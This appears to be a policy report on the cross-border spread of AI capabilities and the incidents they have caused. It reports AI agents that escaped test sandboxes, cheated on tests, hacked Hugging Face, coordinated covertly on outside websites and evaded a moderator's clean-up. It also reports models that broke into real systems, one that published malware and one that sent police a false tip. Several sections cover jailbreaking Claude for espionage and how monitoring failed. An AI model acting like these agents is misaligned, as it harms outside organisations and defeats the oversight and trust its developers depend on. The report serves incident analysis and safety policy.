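### Published research and open weights

Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 research paper, and developers everywhere could copy it. Ideas also travel from China to the United States. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a training method for its R1 reasoning model, and American researchers began reproducing it within weeks. OpenAI had released a comparable model, o1-preview, 130 days earlier, in September 2024. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the company did not explain how it had trained the model. In theory, full and immediate publication could also slow a race by removing the advantage of being first.

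Open-weight release gives developers in other countries the trained model itself as well as the idea behind it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Open release is the best documented of all the channels, and it currently spreads capabilities mostly from China to the rest of the world.

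### Distillation

Companies openly train models on the outputs of their own stronger models, and the method works. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with help from its R1 model, and published the results.

The dispute is over secret distillation of American models. In the most detailed accusation so far, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But the evidence is in Anthropic's own account records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. Even if the count is accurate, it doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

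The evidence against GLM-5.2 is weaker. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because closed American models often refuse to build attacks, and a model can't learn from answers that another model refuses to give. If this explanation is right, safeguards on the leading country's models slow the spread of capabilities as well as misuse. But GLM-5.3 improved rapidly at building attacks a month later, which suggests that developers in other countries can get past this limit by other means.

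### Theft and the movement of staff

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese technology companies. The verdict establishes that an insider stole secrets for China's benefit, but those secrets were about the machines used to train models, not the parameters of a model.

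Parameters have also leaked without a foreign state breaking in. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. A stolen frontier model would be more dangerous than a distilled copy, because the thief would have all of its abilities and could remove the safeguards. It would also be harder to detect, since a government that stole one would have good reason to keep it secret.

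Staff who change employers can legally take knowledge with them. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, and the company released its Hy4 model less than a year later. His contribution to the model is not public, and nothing suggests that he took confidential files. A 2025 study by the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work, while nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Restrictions on foreign students or staff would therefore not have affected most of the team.

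### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Chips help a country that is behind do its own research, so they matter even if it copies nothing. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed these weaker chips for China to comply with American export rules, and could legally sell them there until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023.

Smuggling is also well established. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a smuggling case in October 2025. According to the US Justice Department, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips over about seven months. The case doesn't show which developers, if any, trained models on the chips.

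A Chinese company can rent chips in another country's data center and train a model on them over the internet, without importing them. This was often legal until November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) describes how overseas data centers gave Chinese laboratories access to Nvidia chips that they couldn't import.

### How long the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview lasted

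Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a model as good at hacking. How much time this gave them depends on the standard used to judge whether another model is as good.

| Open model | Weights available | Days after 7 April | Evidence of similar ability |
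|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 70 | Similar at finding flaws, far behind at building attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August | 140 | Nearly the same score for building attacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 208 to 237 | Matched the newer Mythos 5 on simulated networks |

Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting certain flaws. This similarity is too narrow to count as parity, and GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview at building attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent when CAISI ran ExploitBench.

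Zhipu reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 on the same test and put the weights online on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Zhipu ran the test itself, and its figures for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were two or three points higher than CAISI's. If its figure for GLM-5.3 is too high by the same amount, the model scored about nine-tenths as high as Mythos Preview. In a direct comparison reported by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain.

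On this evidence, defenders had about 140 days, or four and a half months. But on Epoch AI's broader hacking index, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

Evidence for longer attacks came later, when UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. As in the institute's earlier tests, the networks had no active defenders. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about five months. It was seven to eight months if measured from the announcement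 of Mythos Preview to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

Only organisations with access could make full use of this time. Fasano and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's account, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Repairs were much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Some maintainers may have made repairs without anyone updating the ledger, but it lists only about 4 percent of the flaws as fixed, which suggests that 140 days was too short.

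A repair can help attackers before it reaches users. The makers of Firefox publish changes to its code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use these changes to develop a working attack, which it did for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need enough time to deliver repairs to users as well as write them.

### What a short lag does to the risk

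A restriction by one country or company delays misuse by months. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November, foreigners could download a Chinese model that performed as well in the British tests. The order may still have been worthwhile if defenders used those months to prepare, but it also kept the model from defenders abroad.

If open models trail the leading country's models by a steady lag, the leader's research determines when everyone faces a new danger. Suppose the lag is six months, and American developers reach a dangerous capability in January 2028 instead of January 2029 because AI has sped up their research. An unrestricted version would appear in July 2028 instead of July 2029, even if the Americans never released theirs. Their decision to develop the capability would affect the rest of the world more than their decision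 to restrict access to it.

A steady lag between two countries is consistent with copying, but it could also arise if developers in both drew on the same published ideas and bought better chips every year. In that case, followers might not slow down if the leader did. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected as the company extended the model's later training. If that is right, a follower can develop a dangerous ability without copying it from anyone or particularly wanting it.

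The danger from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays constant. UK AISI found that the lag had stayed about the same since July, but that open models had become much more capable. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could take over the institute's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had done so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

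### Defence and safety research spread too

Downloadable models help criminals, but they also help people who study AI and defend against it. UK AISI uses open-weight models in some of its safety research because certain experiments require direct access to a model's parameters. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to a foreign company, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the hospital's copy.

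Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

Experience so far gives some support to defenders of open release. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the six weeks after Zhipu released its weights. But six weeks is a short time, and the developer has no logs to examine when attackers run a model privately. The argument for openness is also stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be updated to fix vulnerabilities the way software can.

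### Attempts to slow the spread

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 it also put the Chinese developer Zhipu on a trade blacklist. Zhipu still produced the open model most capable at hacking 19 months later, so the controls have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. The controls may have kept them further behind, but nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips.

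We can't settle this from the trend in the lag, because estimates differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The British institute found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that the overall lag was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek R1.

Controls aimed at very large training runs can miss dangerous abilities that a company adds to a strong base model it already has. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes every improvement to later training. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 in about two months. Later training also takes computing power, but it doesn't require building a new base model.

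The newest American rule addresses rented chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips that will go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centers are (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips. Companies that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its effects, but having fewer chips could plausibly lead to a longer wait between models.

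Such a delay would matter even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a developer's models are five months behind on release day and it releases one every six months, its lag grows to 11 months just before the next release and averages eight. With a release every 12 months, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. Models from other Chinese developers would partly make up for the longer wait unless the rule delayed them as well. The effect cannot appear in any model released so far, because developers trained those models before the rule began.

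## Harmful incidents that have crossed borders

People have used AI models to attack targets in other countries, and AI agents have caused unintended trouble abroad. These incidents are the most direct evidence that one country's models can harm people elsewhere. None came close to a catastrophe. Outsiders know far more about incidents involving American models than about those involving Chinese models.

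### Deliberate attacks

In the best-documented attack, a group that was probably Chinese used an American AI model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them and took private data. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, says only that a link to China is likely.

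Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests and did not allow access from China. In September 2025, the month it discovered the attacks, it also barred majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Chhabra told senators. The group got access anyway and hid its purpose from the model. Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring and, over the next ten days, closed accounts and warned the targets.

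Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. This estimate does not measure how much harm Claude added. State-backed hackers stole data long before they had AI, so this group might have broken into some of the same organisations without it, only more slowly. Claude also made up some login details and presented public information as secret. The case is therefore better evidence that a closed model's safeguards can fail against a foreign state than that AI greatly increased the damage.

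The attacks that authorities warned about a year later are harder to trace to particular models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attackers who used cheap open models or resold access to other models. Resold access weakens a closed model's protections, because the reseller can hide the real customer from the developer. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and judged that capable open models would make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

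Reports of data breaches also rose in Japan that autumn. Some of the breaches may have involved AI, but a count of reports can't show how many did, where the attackers were or which models they used. One break-in at a company that stores data for many others could also lead to dozens of reports.

The FBI issued its own warning about AI-enabled attacks in December. Such attacks probably became more common, since there were signs of trouble in three countries at about the same time. But linking them to one country's AI development practices would require details of individual attacks, including which models the attackers used.

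### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had built only for internal research. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026).

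METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents improvised a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined the attack.

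The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating. They wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued, while a few refused to take part.

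OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Tampering with them could have done much wider harm, because developers in many countries build on them.

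Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's first security alert came on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had not been running its usual monitors on these tests, and later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke in. In late May, some employees had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was.

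### Message boards on foreign websites

OpenAI's agents had already crossed borders by then, with much milder effects. In May 2026, agents began using DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, to swap answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that two outside researchers found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August while searching the internet for this kind of activity. The evidence pointed to OpenAI because about half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to the company, and its employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had known for weeks but confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

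Other investigators then found similar messages on more than ten other sites. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) lists a link-shortening service at the University of Toronto and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. The researchers who found the first site think OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to post on it.

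The known harm was small. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and Reuters compared the activity to spam. But when the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages to get around the clean-up. This was a trivial case of agents resisting a person's attempt to stop them, the behaviour that makes loss of control dangerous.

### Incidents with Claude

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says three organisations were affected. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had published stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems.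 The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic did not name the organisations or their countries.

The usual filters and monitoring were off during these tests. Anthropic had also told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the tests. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but the older Claude Opus 4.7 continued.

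The misunderstanding doesn't fully explain what happened. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, first reasoned that doing so would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. When UK AISI tested the same model in July 2026 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

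In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In one test, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had forbidden the model to enter personal data or make purchases, but not to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that other Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data.

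### Which incidents crossed a border

| Incident | Model from | Where the harm fell | Did it cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | United States | Organisations around the world | Yes |
| Attacks in the British and American warnings | Not identified | Not identified | Probably |
| Japanese data breaches | Unknown | Japan | Unknown |
| Attack on Hugging Face | United States | An American company with users worldwide | Not clearly |
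| Message boards | United States | German-language, Canadian and Polish websites, among others | Yes |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | United States | Three undisclosed organisations | Unknown |
| UK AISI's test | United States | No known harm | No, but it could have |
| Claude's false police tip | United States | United States | No, but it could have |

The incidents that stayed within one country could easily have crossed a border. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on randomly chosen web pages, so it might have sent its false tip to a foreign police force. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold useful files, and they could have attacked a company in France or Japan for the same reason.

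### What the incidents say about national practice

In every case above where the model is known, it came from Anthropic or OpenAI. These companies also came first and second in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of safety practices, so publishing a lot about safety doesn't prevent incidents. Their safety work is still useful, though. OpenAI had not protected its own experiments with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It found that running its models with them made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the hacking test.

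Safety frameworks that focus on a model's release can miss this kind of danger, because the harm happens before any customer has access. Agents being tested may be especially risky, since developers remove safeguards to measure what the agents can do. A country that required careful release decisions but ignored internal testing would still expose its neighbours to such accidents.

The evidence of harm from Chinese models is less direct. The NCSC's warning mentions cheap open models, and the strongest open models mostly come from China, so Chinese models probably contributed to the attacks. But no incident described here can be traced to a particular Chinese model. In the Hugging Face attack, a Chinese model helped the victim. The company used GLM-5.2 to analyze the intrusion because the safeguards on leading commercial models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and had blocked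 the work.

### Uneven reporting and uncertain attribution

Counting public incidents would be a poor way to compare countries. Suppose that developers in countries A and B each have 20 serious incidents in a year. Developers in A notice 80 percent and publish three-quarters of those, so the public learns about 12. Developers in B notice 40 percent and publish a quarter of those, so the public learns about two. Country A would appear six times as dangerous as country B.

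The record of real incidents has a similar bias, because developers of closed models can watch for misuse and report it, while developers of open models mostly can't. Anthropic labels 37 groups or campaigns in a single misuse report from September 2026. That count covers only Claude, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that the most capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. Chinese developers also rarely publish safety results, so the smaller number of known accidents with Chinese agents is only weak evidence that those agents behave better.

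Developers can miss incidents even when they look for them. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic, in its first review, overlooked a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it later while gathering material for METR.

Public databases also introduce errors. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, has at least three entries about the takeover of DseWiki. Two give the wrong year. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting entries would therefore count this one incident at least three times.

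It can also be hard to tell whose model caused an incident. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions but couldn't tell whether the model behind them was open or closed. Within days, OpenAI came forward and said the model was its own. In a similar attack on a power grid or a military network during a crisis, a government might blame a hostile state before any company realised that its agents were responsible.

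### From these incidents to a catastrophe

Rendall and colleagues fear a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. In the incidents so far, people regained control by closing accounts, ending tests and replacing stolen passwords. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, which suggests that the agents depended on computers OpenAI could switch off. To do lasting worldwide harm, they would have needed somewhere else to run, enough money or stolen computing power to continue, and a way to cause severe damage.

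Some of those steps are less remote than they were. OpenAI's agents used one outside account to relay their activity and another to store data, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. But their aim was narrow, and they often interfered with one another. Nothing in these events shows that they had a goal of permanently escaping human control.

A record without catastrophes provides only limited reassurance. Suppose there have been 60 serious incidents and none became catastrophic. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 60 would be about 5 percent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The record would make a chance much higher than 5 percent per incident implausible, but it could not rule out one or two percent. It would also be weak evidence about the next 60 incidents if the models involved were more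 capable.

People worried about catastrophe reply that near-misses matter because they reveal weaknesses before a disaster. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators agrees in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and adds that it might be the last warning people get. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have outsiders independently investigate the causes of the worst ones. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

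There is good evidence that companies can learn from these events. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents of its own within another day, although the earliest dated from April. It has since built a system that detects agents trying to break out of a test and blocks them in real time, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Bot Mutiny reports that in October Anthropic announced it had also turned off live internet access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring works. OpenAI now monitors more of its training and testing. When a severe alert comes in, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

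A near-miss helps only if someone notices it, understands it and tells others. OpenAI missed a chance to do this in May, and said nothing about the German website until journalists found out. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that European rules set no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm, a category that includes many near-misses.

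METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack also had limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that AI companies should give investigators the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

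Lessons from near-misses can cross borders too. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so companies in China and elsewhere will have to contain agents like these. Before running similar tests, they can now read how OpenAI's precautions failed. American developers would get the same benefit from Chinese companies' mistakes only if those companies published them.

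## How other countries respond when one changes its AI practice

A country can push its rivals to race, or encourage them to be careful by setting an example, only if they react to what it does. Since 2023, developers have clearly reacted to foreign products, but there is much less evidence that restraint in one country has led to restraint in another.

### Telling a response from a coincidence

Timing alone is weak evidence that one change was a response to another, because in a busy industry almost any change comes soon after some other change. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has an independent one-in-six chance of revising its safety rules in any two-month period. Even if the rivals pay no attention to the company, the chance that at least one revises its rules within two months of a change by the company is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60 percent.

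The reasons people give for a decision are useful evidence, but people choose them with an audience in mind. An executive who wants to release a model early may find it easier to blame China than the company's investors, and Transformer shows how often American companies have cited China in support of policies that suited them. The best evidence would come from comparing developers affected by a foreign change with similar developers that weren't. Such comparisons are hard to find because a new model usually reaches every developer on the same day.

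### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Some companies say in their safety frameworks that their precautions may depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might lower its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

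Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones make sense if an equally dangerous model is already available, but they also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If a rival's safeguards were half as strong as OpenAI's, OpenAI could weaken its own until they were only slightly stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, shows how such exceptions can grow:

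- The first version, from September 2023, allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would act only after consulting governments.
- In October 2024, the company extended the exception to any developer that passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.
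- In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". This is direct evidence of race pressure, because admitting it did nothing for the reputation of a company known for caution. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that had turned against regulation and the difficulty of proving that a model was below a threshold. Investors' interests may also have mattered, since Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier and a promise to stop work could have cost them a lot.

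### Pressure at home and from abroad

These later clauses don't distinguish foreign competitors from domestic ones, and the best-documented cases of haste involve American companies competing with each other. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red". Two months later, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on some models from months to days while competing with Meta, Google and xAI.

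Chinese companies also react to one another. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Max model on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday and nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The timing suggests that Alibaba was in a hurry, though it doesn't show that the company skipped any tests.

OpenAI released its o3-mini model roughly on schedule, although the company also seemed to be hurrying in response to R1. Before R1 came out, Altman had announced that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. On 27 January, he called the new competitor invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some releases, and o3-mini came out four days later. Anyone who relied only on stated reasons might have wrongly concluded that R1 had sped up the release.

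OpenAI's release of open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since 2019, is a clearer case of foreign influence. Altman told CNBC that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was a factor in the decision, though not the only one. The US government had also begun to encourage open models, and Meta had won over many developers with its Llama series.

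Competition from China therefore probably helped persuade OpenAI to release models that it couldn't later recall. Despite that pressure, OpenAI postponed the release to run more safety tests. It retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could achieve.

The evidence that companies cut safety work under domestic pressure is stronger than the evidence that they do so under foreign pressure. If companies really behave this way, removing foreign competition would not end the race. In Gan's model, three companies in one country race even without a foreign rival.

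### From Seoul to Beijing

Safety promises have spread between countries more easily than safety practices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to test their models for severe risks and to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. These also covered adversarial testing, greater openness about models, and teams responsible for safety.

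Imitation is plausible because the two sets of commitments are similar and Zhipu signed both. But in July 2024, between the two sets, the Chinese Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, so the Chinese companies may have been following their own government. They may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers. The Seoul text goes further on one point, since the companies that signed it agreed to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

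Signing commitments had a limited effect on what companies did. Zhipu and the French company Mistral both signed in Seoul, yet neither had published a safety framework by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek published its rules for systemic risk almost two years after signing the Chinese commitments. Countries converged rapidly if measured by signatures, but very little before autumn 2026 if measured by published frameworks.

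Government AI safety institutes spread in a similar way. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and others followed. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association links existing universities, laboratories and policy groups and mainly represents China abroad, so it differs substantially from the British institute, which tests models itself.

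The order of events and the founders' description suggest that China was responding to foreign institutes. It needed a body that could talk to them, whatever its domestic plans. The same month, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "Safety" from its own in June. China's association kept the word, so the foreign influence was limited.

### Whether European rules change conduct elsewhere

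Regulators of a large market can influence foreign companies without persuading those companies' governments. If the EU requires safety tests and a company doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model, it may release the tested version everywhere. Political scientists call this the Brussels effect. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and are a good test of whether this happens with AI.

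OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, but all three had published safety frameworks before the code existed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security in July 2025 and published its full framework a few weeks later. European rules may have contributed, but xAI had already promised such a framework in Seoul and published a draft. Since January 2026, California has also required frameworks from large developers, which makes any continuing European effect harder to isolate.

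Meta refused to sign the code, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the EU from using them. Meta had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable, mainly in connection with privacy law. A developer can therefore respond to strict rules in one market by leaving it, without changing what it does elsewhere.

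Europe's clearest influence so far has been on reporting. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU after its agents took over the German programming website, although the agents had been working on an American company's tests. But reports to a regulator can stay confidential, and a company can file one without changing how it runs its tests.

Foreign competition can also contribute to a government's decision to delay AI rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, partly to help European companies compete. But European businesses had also lobbied for a delay, the technical standards were not ready, and the US government had criticised European technology rules. Foreign competition was therefore at most one of several causes, and these rules have little to do with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

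### Amodei's call for worldwide pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked the whole industry to pace capability development, which means slowing or pausing it so that safety work can catch up. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer and that commercial incentives could lead to a race to the bottom. He wanted pacing to be worldwide, which would require China's cooperation.

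His position had changed since the spring and early summer. In June he still presented international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls to separate itself from autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the September essay is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause, since both rest on the assumption that restraint by one company achieves little unless its rivals join in.

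The immediate causes seem to have been domestic. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, traces the week's events to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post that drew 172 million views, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Alarm was already growing because of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's essay came out four days after the resignation, although he wrote that he had been changing his mind for months.

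By that evening, his American rivals, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, had come out against slowing down. The companies that agreed also wanted the government to make the slowdown apply to everyone, so they did not have to give up anything until their rivals slowed down too.

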